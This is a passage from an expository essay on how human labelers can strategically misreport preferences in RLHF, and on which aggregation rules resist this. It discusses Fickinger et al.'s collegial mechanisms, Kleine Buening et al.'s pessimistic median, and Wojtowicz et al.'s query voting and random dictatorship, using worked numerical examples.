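where *c* sets how strongly training favours high scores. The third row is the case where *c* is 1 and the model initially gives all three answers equally often. As *c* grows, the model approaches the first row, and small differences in score have large effects. The earlier behaviour also matters, since a liar who raises the score of an answer the model almost never gave will see little change unless *c* is large.

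### Gaining by feigning certainty

Real people's labels are noisy, and under the Bradley–Terry formula, consistent labels count as a sign of strong preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this makes pooled RLHF manipulable again, even for a model that samples between two answers. Anyone who contributes labels gains by acting more certain than they are, and gains more the more certain they act.

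In the example with humour and detail, if the system pools the labels for that one pair and both people label honestly, the first person chooses b 56% of the time and the second 38%, so the model gives b 47% of the time. If the first person always chooses b, this rises to 69%. Her expected utility goes up by about 0.05, and the second person's goes down by about 0.11. The effect is larger if the model favours high scores more strongly. With *c* at 20, her always choosing b would raise the chance of b from 8% to over 99%.

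The second person can respond by always choosing a, which brings the chance of b to 50%. Both are then exaggerating as much as they can, so neither can gain any more by it. This is the noise-free case, where pooled RLHF is strategyproof. But the labels no longer show how strongly the two people feel, so the system can only count how many people prefer each answer.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that exaggeration has little effect when people already choose decisively. Someone who honestly chooses their favourite 95% of the time can raise that only to 100%. In a pool of 20 people with equal shares, this changes the model's behaviour on that query by a quarter of a percentage point. Exaggeration matters most on questions where many people have mild preferences, because their honest labels are close to random.

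Feigning certainty isn't obviously dishonest. In the example, the first person always picks the answer she really prefers. Kleine Buening and colleagues would count this as misreporting, because she labels as a person with stronger preferences would. But someone who read both answers more carefully might also choose b every time. Greater consistency improves the data if the noise comes from carelessness, but makes them misleading if it comes from weak preferences. The labels look the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from them whether to object.

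This also explains how the third group's result fits with the second's. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe their noise-free result as complementary to that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose labelers can change how often they choose an answer as well as which one they choose. Pooling limits what a labeler can achieve this way, because the most anyone can do is choose the same answer every time. In the emoji example, the eleventh person would supply one label in eleven, so she could change the behaviour of a pooled system that sampled between the two answers by at most 9 percentage points, whereas the system that estimated her weights separately let her outweigh the other ten people.

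### Supplying more labels than others

Under pooling, a person's influence is proportional to their share of the labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore require the designer to fix the shares in advance, so that they don't depend on what people report. This is realistic when a company pays annotators to label a set number of pairs, but less so when a chatbot learns from ratings its users volunteer, because users decide how many to give.

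Suppose ten people give 100 labels each. One of them then opens nine more accounts and gives another 100 labels from each. She now supplies 1,000 of the 1,900 labels, so her influence rises from 10% to 53%, although every label is honest. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part several times under different names. Random dictatorship is strategyproof but not false-name-proof, because someone with ten entries in the draw is ten times as likely to be picked as someone with one.

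A system that estimates each person's preferences separately can limit the effect of extra labels by counting each account once, but it then has to combine the estimates. Conitzer and colleagues propose several designs of this kind, including one that predicts how each member of the population would rate an answer and combines the predicted ratings under an explicit rule. They want people to be able to see and debate this rule, which is only implicit when one model is fitted to everyone's pooled labels. They also warn that evaluators may rate strategically. In their example, an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, and expects others to rate it higher, gives it 0 to pull down the average. Using the median instead would remove this incentive, as in the thermostat example.

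Conitzer and colleagues mention that people may have less incentive to manipulate if they don't know the others' preferences or which rule the system will use. They add that designers often can't guarantee that people won't know these things, just as they can't rely on secrecy to keep a computer secure. How much ignorance discourages manipulation depends on the lie. The a-supporter in the Borda example needed to know how the others would vote, because the same false ballot could make c win. But in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, a labeler in pooled RLHF gains by feigning certainty whatever the other labelers do, so she only needs to know which answer she prefers.

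## The view that honesty follows when demonstrations have real consequences

A labeler can feign certainty without giving anything up, because her answers have no direct effect on her life. But if someone who would rather be gardening cleans all morning to mislead a robot that is watching her, she loses a morning of gardening, whatever the robot learns. In December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues proposed relying on this kind of loss to discourage misreporting. They call a mechanism "collegial" when people reveal their preferences through work that matters to them. They argue that people will be honest if enough of their reward comes from that work rather than from the robot.

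In the model, each person maximizes a consequence weight β times the reward from their own demonstration, plus the reward they expect from the robot's later behaviour. When β is zero, only the robot's behaviour matters, and Gibbard's theorem applies. As β grows, people lose more by giving a demonstration that does not match their preferences.

### How much has to be at stake

Suppose a false demonstration is worth at least one unit less to a person than their best one, so that they lose at least β by giving it. If the robot's behaviour can be worth anything from 0 to *M* to them, a lie can gain them at most *M*. Lying therefore leaves them worse off whenever β exceeds *M*.

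Proposition 2 in the December paper appears to rest on this reasoning. It states that every mechanism is straightforward if β > *M*, provided that all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. Whole numbers ensure that any loss is at least one unit. Proposition 3 allows other numbers and defines γ as the smallest gap, for any person, between their highest reward and their next highest. The condition becomes

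$$\beta > \frac{M}{\gamma}$$

so if rewards go up to 10 and the smallest gap is 0.5, β must exceed 20.

The propositions cover every mechanism, including those that reward lying when β is zero. They are compatible with Gibbard's theorem because he assumed that people might rank the outcomes in any order. Here the full outcome includes a person's own demonstration, and someone with a large β always prefers outcomes in which their demonstration went well. A large β therefore restricts preferences, much like the assumption that everyone in the thermostat example has a single favourite temperature.

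As stated, the bounds are correct only for a robot that acts for a single step. Fickinger and colleagues define *M* as a cap on the reward from one step, but a robot that acts for *T* steps can produce a total reward of up to *T* × *M*. Suppose three people share a robot that works for ten hours. It spends all ten on whatever task at least two people did in their first hour, and stays idle if there is no such task. Ben values an hour of gardening at 2, an hour of cleaning at 1, and cooking or an idle robot at 0. *M* is therefore 2, and by these bounds a β of 3 should be enough to keep him honest.

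If one of the others starts by cleaning and the other by cooking, the robot sits idle if Ben demonstrates honestly. If he cleans for his first hour instead, he loses one unit, which counts as 3, but the robot cleans for ten hours, which is worth 10 to him. If both others start by gardening, he does better to garden throughout. His best demonstration depends on theirs, so the mechanism is not straightforward. To repair Proposition 2, we can require β to exceed *T* × *M*, which is 20 here, or let *M* cap the reward from a whole course of action.

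Proposition 3 also requires γ to be a gap between whole courses of action, rather than between single rewards. Suppose someone's first hour is worth 1 whatever she does, and she can spend the second in a room worth 0.51, 0.50 or 0. The highest single reward is 1 and the next is 0.51, so γ is 0.49 and the stated bound is just over 2. But if she chooses the middle room over the best one, she loses only 0.01, multiplied by β, which is a small loss if it keeps the robot out of the worst room.

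No value of β solves the problem of ties. Suppose Ben likes gardening and cleaning equally and dislikes cooking, and the robot does whatever most of the three people demonstrate. Ben should garden if the other two demonstrate gardening and cooking, but clean if they demonstrate cleaning and cooking. Neither demonstration is worse for him than the other, so his best choice depends on the others however large β is. This does little harm, because he likes both tasks best. With the bounds repaired, the propositions support a slightly weaker conclusion, that nobody gains by giving a demonstration that is worse for them than another they could have given.

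### Three voters and three options

Smaller stakes prevent only some lies. To measure how many, Fickinger and colleagues use the three-person election in which a third of all utility functions were manipulable when people cared only about the result. In this version, people vote for an option by doing it, and the robot then does whatever got the most votes. A person's utilities, from the favourite option down, are *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, and they add up to 1.

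A person directly earns β*u*₁ by voting for their favourite, or β*u*₂ by voting for their second choice. The table shows what the robot does in each case.

| How the other two vote | Robot's choice if you vote for your favourite | Robot's choice if you vote for your second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both for the same option | That option | That option |
| For your favourite and your second choice | Your favourite | Your second choice |
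| For your favourite and your third choice | Your favourite | A three-way tie |
| For your second and third choices | A three-way tie | Your second choice |

As before, lying can help only in the last row, where it replaces a tie worth 1/3 on average. It now pays if

$$(1+\beta)\,u_2 > \beta\, u_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

or equivalently if *u*₂ − 1/3 is more than β(*u*₁ − *u*₂). The left side of this second version is the gain from the robot, and the right side is the cost of doing the second choice oneself. Voting for the third choice never helps, since it cannot be worth more than 1/3.

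Someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gains about 0.07 from the lie and loses 0.1 × β, so they stop lying once β exceeds 2/3. Someone with utilities of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07 likes the top two options almost equally. They gain about 0.12 and lose only 0.03 × β, so they keep lying until β is nearly 4.

We can work out the share of utility functions for which lying ever pays by drawing them as points in a triangle. With the options in order of preference, its corners are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The line where lying breaks even is straight and passes through the last corner. It therefore divides the triangle's area in the same proportion as it divides the opposite side, where *u*₃ is zero. On that side, *u*₂ runs from 0 to 1/2, and lying pays when

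$$u_2 > \frac{\beta + 1/3}{1 + 2\beta}$$

The part of the side above this value is a share

$$\frac{1}{3(1+2\beta)}$$

of its length. This is 1/3 when β is 0 and 1/9 when β is 1, which agrees with Proposition 4 in the December paper. At a β of 10 it is about 1.6%. It never reaches zero, because there are always some people who like their top two options almost equally.

The July paper by Fickinger and colleagues instead gives 1/9 as the share of utility functions that are manipulable when people announce a preference but not when they demonstrate it. By the formula, that share should be 1/3 − 1/9, or 2/9, and 1/9 is the share that remains manipulable when people demonstrate. The paper correctly claims that anyone who can gain by a false demonstration could also have gained by a false announcement.

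In this election, preventing lies does not necessarily help the group. In a three-way tie, the robot chooses at random, and the three people's utilities total 1 on average. The lie replaces this lottery with an action that is the liar's second choice and another voter's favourite. If we draw the other two people's utilities at random, the total for that action averages more than 1.1.

### Showing the same thing many times

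Asking for more demonstrations can increase what a person loses by lying. In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues studied a robot that several people take turns operating. They adapted the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice in which a player pulls one of several slot-machine arms each turn. In their version, the people already know what each option is worth to them, and the robot sees which options they choose but not how much they enjoy them. Each person gets *T* turns, and then the robot acts once.

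Let *q* be the share of a person's turns on which they choose a favourite, and let γ now be the gap between their favourite and their next-best option. Theorem 7 in the July paper states that if

$$T > \frac{u_1}{(1-q)\,\gamma}$$

then some fully honest strategy beats any strategy with a lower share of honest turns than *q*, whatever the others do. Each dishonest turn costs at least γ, while the robot's single action can never be worth more than *u*₁. If Ben values gardening, cleaning and cooking at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, then with more than 50 turns it never pays him to be honest less than 90% of the time.

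The robot can tolerate some false choices if it counts each person's most frequent choice as their vote. To cast a false vote, Ben must then choose a false option on at least half of his turns. The paper concludes that nobody can gain by doing this if the number of turns, *T*, is more than twice the highest possible value of a favourite divided by the smallest possible gap. For people like Ben, that threshold is 2 × 0.5 / 0.1, or 10 turns. With 11 turns, he would have to clean at least six times and lose at least 0.6, which is more than the robot's action could be worth to him.

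This theorem also seems to need the assumption that people do not react to each other's choices. In the July model, people benefit from what the robot does on everyone's turns, and they may respond to each other's earlier choices. Suppose Ana cleans whenever Ben has just cleaned and cooks whenever he has just gardened. Each time Ben cleans, he loses 0.1 on his own turn and gains 0.3 on hers, so he gains by cleaning however many turns they have. Ana might well behave this way if she wants the robot to clean. The result holds if people cannot see each other's choices or do not react to them, but housemates can see each other's choices and react to them.

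### The gridworld with real stakes

In the December paper, Fickinger and colleagues also returned to the simulated grid in which one person had misled a robot with a false demonstration. They kept the first person always honest and varied β, which is how much the second person cared about their own demonstration. When β rose above about 100, the second person had an incentive to be honest, and the social welfare from the robot's behaviour increased significantly. The lie in the grid had been harming the group, unlike the lie in the three-person election.

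The threshold depends on the units used in the experiment. The solver weighs the reward from the demonstration against the squared distance from the target feature counts, not against the reward from the robot. Missing the target by ten of the 40 steps on one feature adds 100 to the penalty, and missing it by 20 adds 400. A different grid or distance measure would give another threshold, so the result does not show that people must care 100 times as much about their own work as about the robot's. The experiment does support the general prediction that a strategic person becomes honest when their own demonstration matters enough.

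### Why honest demonstrations are not enough

A person who always does what they like best shows the robot only their favourite. As before, Ana values an hour of the robot's time in the kitchen, the garage and the garden at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values it at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The garage has the highest combined value, 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the kitchen or the garden. But Ana demonstrates the kitchen and Ben demonstrates the garden, so the robot has no reason to consider the garage.

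Honesty is even in each person's own interest here. If the robot chooses at random between their two demonstrations, each person's expected value is 0.3. Both would get 0.4 if they both demonstrated the garage, but either could then switch back to their favourite, raising their own expected value to 0.5 and cutting the other's to 0.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off. The robot could avoid it if it had both people's utilities, but honest demonstrations of favourites do not reveal them.

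The July paper measures the problem by regret, the total welfare a robot loses by not choosing the best option from the start. It considers a robot that first watches people act and then commits to one option. With one person who always picks their favourite, regret is zero, because that person's first choice is the best action and gives the robot all the information it needs. With several people, regret can grow in proportion to time. In the example, average welfare is 0.3 per turn instead of 0.4, so regret is 100 after 1,000 turns, although nobody has lied.

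People who occasionally choose something other than their favourite can reveal more about their preferences. In the July paper's model of imperfect choice, people pick better options more often, and how much more often depends on how much better those options are. If Ana sometimes worked in the garage and almost never in the garden, the robot could learn that the garage was an acceptable compromise. High stakes remove this information because people then lose a lot by choosing anything but their favourite.

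The result of zero regret for one person also depends on the value of each option never changing. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the person see a changing state of the world that the assistant cannot see. The total shortfall from their target of about 63% of the best achievable reward grows no faster than roughly *T* to the power of 3/4. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, whereas with Ana and Ben it stays at 0.1.

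### Asking for more than the favourite

To learn about compromises, Fickinger and colleagues designed a procedure that leads people to reveal their whole ranking. It runs for *M* rounds, where *M* is the number of options, and each person names one option per round. The robot ignores an option that the same person has already named. Otherwise, it carries out the option, which gives that person its reward, and adds 1/*t* to the option's score, where *t* is the round number.

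Since people can enjoy each option only once and prefer rewards sooner, they have a reason to name their favourite first and then work down. After each round, the robot may also stop and pick an option completely at random. The chance of stopping is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2^{1/M}}$$

which makes the chance of getting through all *M* rounds exactly one half. (The July paper gives the stopping chance as 1/2^(1/*M*), which would end the procedure almost immediately.) If the robot completes every round, it picks an option with probability proportional to its score.

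Their procedure is essentially a sequential version of the harmonic voting rule, which *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) describes. The rule gives an option 1/*k* points from each voter who ranks it in position *k*. It then picks an option uniformly at random half the time, and the other half it picks each option with probability proportional to its points.

If people must give complete rankings, this rule is strategyproof even when β is zero. Drawing options in proportion to their points is the same as drawing one person at random and then picking from that person's list, with higher-ranked options more likely. By ranking falsely, people could only make options they like less more likely to be picked when they are drawn. Gibbard's theorem on lotteries allows this kind of mixture, so the incentive to rank honestly does not depend on demonstrations having real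 consequences.

Consequences still affect whether people complete their lists. In the third round, Ana gains nothing from an hour in the garden, and naming it would raise its score. Under the published steps, she can name the kitchen again instead, which has no effect. If an option is worth a little to her, she has to weigh the immediate benefit of naming it against a possibly worse result later, and a larger β makes her more willing to name it.

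Fickinger and colleagues measure the procedure's performance by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable social welfare and the welfare a mechanism delivers. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) traces the concept to Procaccia and Rosenschein, who introduced it in 2006 to measure how much a rule loses when it sees only rankings and not the strength of people's preferences. Proposition 5 states that the procedure's distortion is

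$$O\big(\sqrt{M \log M}\big)$$

meaning that it grows no faster than a constant multiple of this expression.

A short derivation for complete, honest rankings shows where the square root comes from. Let *s* be the best option's score, *N* the number of people, and *H* the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*. Each person's utilities add up to 1, so an option in position *k* is worth at most 1/*k* to them, and the best option's total value is at most *s*. If *s* is large, the scored draw picks the best option fairly often, and the distortion is at most 2*NH*/*s*. If *s* is small, the best option is not much better than a random one, and the distortion is at most 2*Ms*/*N*. The two limits are equal when *s* is *N*√(*H*/*M*), and both are then

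$$2\sqrt{M H}$$

where *H* grows like the logarithm of *M*.

With 100 options this comes to about 46, so the robot guarantees at least 1/46 of the best possible welfare on average. Choosing at random would guarantee only 1/100. With fewer than 13 options, this simple version of the limit is no better than the guarantee for a random choice. No rule based only on rankings can guarantee much more. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* reports that the distortion of every such rule grows at least as fast as √*M*, and presents a rule that matches this rate up to a constant.

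Even with this guarantee, the robot may still miss a compromise. If Ana and Ben give complete rankings, the kitchen and the garden each score 1 + 1/3, and the garage scores 1/2 + 1/2. Including the half of cases in which it chooses at random, the robot picks the garage about 30% of the time, slightly less often than if it always chose at random. A ranking shows that the garage is Ana's second choice, but not that she values it at 0.4 rather than 0.01. Rankings therefore do not help in the example that Fickinger and colleagues use to show that knowing people's favourites is not enough.

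The procedure also requires everyone to try every option. This is feasible for a few household tasks, but not when the options are complete courses of action. The gridworld, for example, has roughly 10²⁴ sequences of 40 moves, and nobody could demonstrate them all.

### When the robot does most of the work

The remedy is weakest where a robot would be most useful. People build robots to do much more than they could do themselves, and the more a robot does after learning from someone, the less that person's demonstration matters by comparison. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledged in July that the weight on the demonstration falls as the robot acts more often.

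Suppose a person demonstrates a task once and the robot then does it 1,000 times. If each occasion matters equally, β is 0.001, and a person can still gain by lying under 33.3% of utility functions in the three-person election, almost the same share as when demonstrations have no consequences. More demonstrations would help, but the number required grows with the robot's workload. In the July model, Ben needed more than 10 turns to remove the benefit of a false vote when the robot acted once afterwards. If it acted 1,000 times, he would need more than 10,000. Meanwhile, the robot would mostly carry out individual favourites instead of what was best for the group.

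Choices with real consequences can still be strategic. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) gives the example of an Instagram user who would enjoy a cat video but skips it to avoid being shown too many more. Skipping one video is a small loss compared with weeks of unwanted recommendations. Another user with the same concern might watch the video but not "like" it, believing that Instagram counts likes and ignores viewing time. Both users act on their beliefs about how the system learns.

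This kind of behaviour can be benign, particularly when a system learns separately about each user. In a model from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), someone who likes two kinds of items gains by clicking on only one kind, and the platform gains too, so the behaviour resembles teaching more than deception. According to *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), people can be expected mostly to choose what they like best from the recommendations they see, but they may answer questions about their preferences inaccurately to influence what they or other users see later. If so, a choice with consequences is better evidence of what people prefer than an answer without them, even if neither is fully reliable.

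The model also assumes that people want the robot to do what they like doing themselves, since the same reward function applies to the demonstration and to the robot's behaviour. But someone who enjoys gardening may want a robot to do the cleaning. If she spends her free morning in the garden, she honestly shows how she likes to spend her time, but the robot wrongly infers that she wants it to garden. Raising β would make the problem worse, because it would give her a stronger reason to garden while the robot was watching.

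Fickinger and colleagues' argument about Microsoft's chatbot Tay has a similar difficulty. They argue that the problem with Tay would not have occurred if it had learned from people's work accounts, where posting obscenities has consequences. That would probably have deterred the pranksters. But employers punish offensive posts whether or not they are sincere, so someone with an unpopular but genuine preference would have a reason to hide it at work. Consequences of this kind can therefore make the data less honest. For the remedy to work, the consequences must be worse for people the further their demonstrations are from what they want.

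Other deterrents to lying, such as payments and many people's dislike of lying, do not depend on the value of the work. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that a designer can make use of this dislike by asking workers for an explicit report, and by adding more possible answers that weaken the incentive to misreport. This may work better for statements than for demonstrations, because Ben can garden for ten hours without saying anything untrue.

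A designer who wants to rely on real consequences could have the robot relearn regularly. If the robot based each week's behaviour only on what people did the week before, a false demonstration would benefit the person who gave it for a week instead of years, and β would be about 1. In the three-person election, this would reduce the share of manipulable utility functions from a third to a ninth. However, the robot would have to discard older evidence, and people who saw each other's choices every week could trade favours as Ana and Ben did.

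In December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues described the problems they had studied as "fairly simple" and called for extensions to more general and realistic ones. They saw their results as reasons for optimism but considered the overall problem of preventing manipulation unsolved. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey from August 2026, still treats alignment with conflicting preferences as partly a problem of mechanism design, because people may report their preferences strategically to influence the final model.

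## The view that honesty should be built into the aggregation rule

When a robot does most of the work, the consequences of people's own demonstrations give them little reason to be honest. The robot's designer can instead choose an aggregation rule under which no one gains by lying, though this rule may serve the group worse than another would if everyone told the truth. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the collection of training data as a problem in which the platform must choose incentives, sampling methods and aggregation rules that still work when annotators try to steer the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for such an aggregation rule because they consider payments impractical in many real applications.

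The emoji example shows why a designer might give up some welfare for a rule that doesn't reward lying. One liar among eleven people cut total welfare from about 1 to 0.01. A random dictatorship would have delivered about 0.91, because ten of the eleven people would have picked the useful answer, and the eleventh could not have changed that by lying.

### The price in the worst case

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof RLHF method can lose a share of at least

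$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of the best achievable welfare, where *k* is the number of people. That is half with two people and 90% with ten. More labels do not help, because the loss remains even if the system learns everyone's reported preferences perfectly.

The proof turns an RLHF method into a voting rule. Each option gets its own feature, so that people's weights can express any ranking. Each voter's ranking is then converted into utilities of 1 for the favourite, slightly less than 1 for the second choice, and close to 0 for everything else. The voting rule elects whichever option the RLHF method picks from these utilities. If nobody can gain by misreporting their weights, nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking either. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a method that does not use chance must then have a dictator or be limited to two outcomes. The table shows a bad case for each, with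 ten people and four options.

| Method | What people want | Average utility of its choice | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | The dictator values a at 1 and b at 0.99. The other nine value b at 1 and a at 0. | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Only c or d can win | All ten value a at 1, b at 0.99, c at 0.01 and d at 0. | At most 0.01 | 1 |

The dictator would hardly mind giving way to the other nine, but the method cannot take that into account. A method limited to two outcomes can fail even when everyone agrees, because the option they all want may not be one of the two.

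The proof for methods that use chance has a gap. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat every such method as a mixture of dictatorships and duples, but Gibbard's theorem also allows other rules in which one person's report decides the outcome. One such rule draws a person at random and tosses a coin between their two favourite options. In the bad case they construct, everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice, so this rule picks the shared second choice half the time and does quite well. The proof can be repaired by placing the shared option lower on everyone's list, below several options that each person likes almost as much as their favourite and nobody else wants.

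Both the repair and the result require many options. Suppose 100 people face four options, and no one values any of them below zero. Picking an option at random, with equal chances, is strategyproof and achieves on average at least a quarter of the best possible welfare, rather than a hundredth.

When there are many options, random dictatorship gives the best possible guarantee. Each of the *k* people has a 1/*k* chance of being drawn and getting their favourite. If no option is worth less than zero to anyone, the group's expected welfare is therefore at least 1/*k* of the maximum, which is the limit in the theorem.

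### Medians on one scale

The bad cases are possible because people may value the options in any way. A designer who can rule out some preferences may do better, as with the median thermostat. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Hervé Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) for this kind of result.

Preferences are single-peaked if each person has one favourite point on a scale and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. The decline can be steeper on one side, as when someone minds cold much more than heat, but it must not reverse. Suppose the third person in the room likes 25 degrees best, is also happy at 18 in a thick jumper, and finds 20 worse than either because it is too warm for the jumper and too cold without it. The other two still want 18 and 20. If the third person honestly reports 25, the median is 20. If they report 15, the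 median is 18, which they prefer to 20.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to people who put weights on several features. Their method, the pessimistic median, uses each person's labels to estimate that person's weights and the range of weights that would fit the labels reasonably well. For every combination of plausible weights, it takes the median across people on each feature separately, which produces a set of plausible medians. It then scores each policy by its value under the median least favourable to that policy, and chooses the highest-scoring policy.

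The method needs policies that can vary each feature independently. Suppose a policy can set humour anywhere from −1 to 1, regardless of its setting for detail. If the median weight on humour is positive, the best setting is 1, and if it is negative, the best setting is −1. Only the sign of the median matters, so the method in effect takes a majority vote on each feature. Someone who wants more humour already counts on the positive side, so raising her reported weight from 0.1 to 10 changes nothing, and reporting a negative weight can only hurt her.

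With an even number of people, the method must use one of the two middle weights instead of averaging them. If two people have weights of 0.1 and −0.5, the average is negative, but the first person could make it positive by reporting 10.

People can gain by lying if the features are not independent. Suppose the system must choose between answer a, which scores 1/2 on both humour and detail, and answer b, which scores 3/4 on humour and 0 on detail. It has people's exact reported weights and picks the answer that is better under the median weights.

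| | Weight on humour | Weight on detail | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Second person | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Third person | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Median if everyone is honest | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Median if the first person reports 0.8 for humour | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The first person gets b instead of a by exaggerating, which lowers total welfare from 1.25 to 1.125. If the system could set humour and detail independently, it would give all three people more of both, and nobody would have a reason to lie.

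The theorem's bad cases also violate the independence assumption. Each option in them has its own feature, so a policy that chooses one option more often must choose the others less often. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the pessimistic median. The violation also suggests that the assumption is demanding, since real answers often trade one quality for another, as when a more detailed answer is usually longer.

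### How the guarantees improve with data

Even with independent features, the pessimistic median is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate people's weights from noisy labels. With high probability, a person's gain from lying is limited by

$$\text{gain} \lesssim \kappa \sqrt{\frac{F}{n}}$$

where *F* is the number of features, *n* is the number of pairs each person labels, and ≲ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Labelling four times as many pairs halves the limit. The factor κ is large if the pairs a person labels reveal little about some of the policies the system could choose. It has to take every policy into account, not just the best one, because other people's reports could lead the system to any of them. Labelers can't influence κ, since it depends only on which pairs they see.

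The hidden constant can also be large. In the proof, it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the highest reward an answer can earn, from about 5 when that reward is 1 to about 150 when it is 5. The factor grows because people who almost always choose the better answer reveal little about how much better they think it is.

Labelers still have an incentive to feign certainty, as they do in pooled RLHF. If the labels leave it unclear whether the median weight on humour is positive or negative, the cautious policy keeps humour neutral. A labeler who wants more humour may be able to remove the doubt by choosing the funnier answer more consistently than she honestly would. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this does not weaken their guarantee for the group, because she exaggerates the strength of her preference but does not misreport its direction.

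That guarantee limits the average welfare lost per person:

$$\text{loss} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{F}{k}} + \kappa^* k \sqrt{\frac{F}{n}}$$

where κ* is like κ but only has to take the best policy into account. The first term covers the difference between the median and the average, and shrinks as more people take part. The second covers errors in estimating people's weights. It shrinks as each person labels more pairs, but it grows with the number of people. If that number doubles, each person must label four times as many pairs to keep the term constant, so the system needs eight times as many labels in total.

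The first term depends on an unstated assumption. The proof assumes only that extreme weights are rare, and concludes that the median is close to the average in a large group. This is true if people's weights are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 60% of people have a weight of −0.1 on humour and 40% have a weight of 1. The average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many people there are. The pessimistic median sets humour to −1, so average welfare is −0.34 when it could have been 0.34. Adding more people and labels would not correct this error, and would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong choice.

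### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that do not need independent features, because people in effect vote on each query, or choice between two answers, that the system will face. People report their weights, the system works out which answer each of them would choose, and a rule converts these votes into a probability of giving the first answer. The rule can differ between queries, so a designer might use a simple majority for most of them but require two thirds for an answer that could be dangerous. The only conditions are that an extra vote for an answer must never make it less likely and that a unanimous vote must settle the query.

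As before, *q* is how often query *z* comes up and *p* is the chance that the system gives the first answer. Let *g* be how much more a particular person values the first answer than the second. The part of her average utility that depends on the votes is

$$\sum_z q_z\, p_z\, g_z$$

and she influences each *p* only through her own vote on that query. If *g* is positive, she wants *p* to be as high as possible, and voting for the first answer can't lower it. If *g* is negative, the same reasoning favours the second answer. Reporting her true weights casts the best vote on every query at once, so she cannot gain by reporting anything else.

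Exaggeration has no effect because votes do not record how strongly people prefer an answer. Someone who multiplies all her weights by ten casts the same votes. She can change her votes by misreporting the balance between her weights, but only by voting against answers she prefers. The person who earlier gained by pretending to dislike detail would vote for the funnier answer here anyway. If another query offered a slightly funnier and much more detailed answer, the pretence would make her vote against it.

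Like Gibbard's theorems, the theorem about (*k* − 1)/*k* does not apply here, because utility adds up across queries. Limiting a rule to two outcomes is harmful when it excludes better options, but each query has only two answers, so the limit excludes none.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also give a more general description of strategyproof rules, based on 1990 work by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. Other people's reports determine a menu of possible results for each person, and the rule gives everyone their favourite item from their own menu. Under majority voting, a person's menu for a query contains both answers if the others are evenly split, and otherwise only one. Lying cannot add anything to a person's own menu. This description does not list the rules that satisfy it, however. Finding them all for people who maximize expected utility is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries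 over a few options, so better strategyproof rules may remain undiscovered.

### Random dictatorship in a single model

Random dictatorship is the version of query voting in which an answer's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can implement it, so there is no need to train a separate model for each person and draw one at random for each query.

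They summarize a model by its impact, which is how much of each feature its choices deliver on average, compared with tossing a coin on every query. If people's utilities are weighted sums of the features, each person is equally well off under any two models with the same impact. They prove that a single model with one set of weights can produce any achievable impact except those at the edge of what is possible, and that such a model can get as close to those as the designer likes. For example, if half of the people always want the funnier answer and half always want the duller one, a random dictatorship gives each answer half the time, as does a single model that puts no weight on humour and samples its answers.

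The single model matches the lottery on average but may treat individual queries differently. It has the same effect on each person's welfare as the lottery does, as long as the designer knows the mix of queries that users will bring.

### When a few people care a great deal

Rules based on votes don't measure how strong each person's preference is. Suppose one person in a group of 100 would gain 1,000 from answer A instead of answer B, and the other 99 would each gain 1 from B. Answer A is better for the group by 901, but a majority vote would choose B, and a random dictatorship would choose B 99% of the time. The votes would be the same if the one person stood to gain only 1 from A, even though B would then be better for the group.

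Compared with tossing a coin, always giving A would raise total welfare by 450.5, while the random dictatorship lowers it by 441.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever odds the designer fixes in advance, there are preferences for which a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible improvement. The worst cases arise when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly wants the opposite, as in the earlier example of the college admissions chatbot.

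This is consistent with the guarantee of 1/*k*, because the two results measure welfare from different starting points. If A is worth 1,000 to one person and nothing to the other 99, and B is worth 1 to each of those 99, a random dictatorship produces a total of 108 on average. That is about 11% of the best possible total, well above the guaranteed 1% but much worse than the average of about 550 from a coin toss.

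Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss from a random dictatorship. The limit is a multiple of the average distance between each person's weights and the group's average weights, so securing honesty this way sacrifices little when people want similar things.

### The loss in four datasets

To see how large the loss might be in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues used four existing datasets of people's choices. They estimated each person's weights from that person's own answers and assumed the system would be asked the same questions. They compared a random dictatorship with equal odds to a system that was given everyone's weights and maximized the total.

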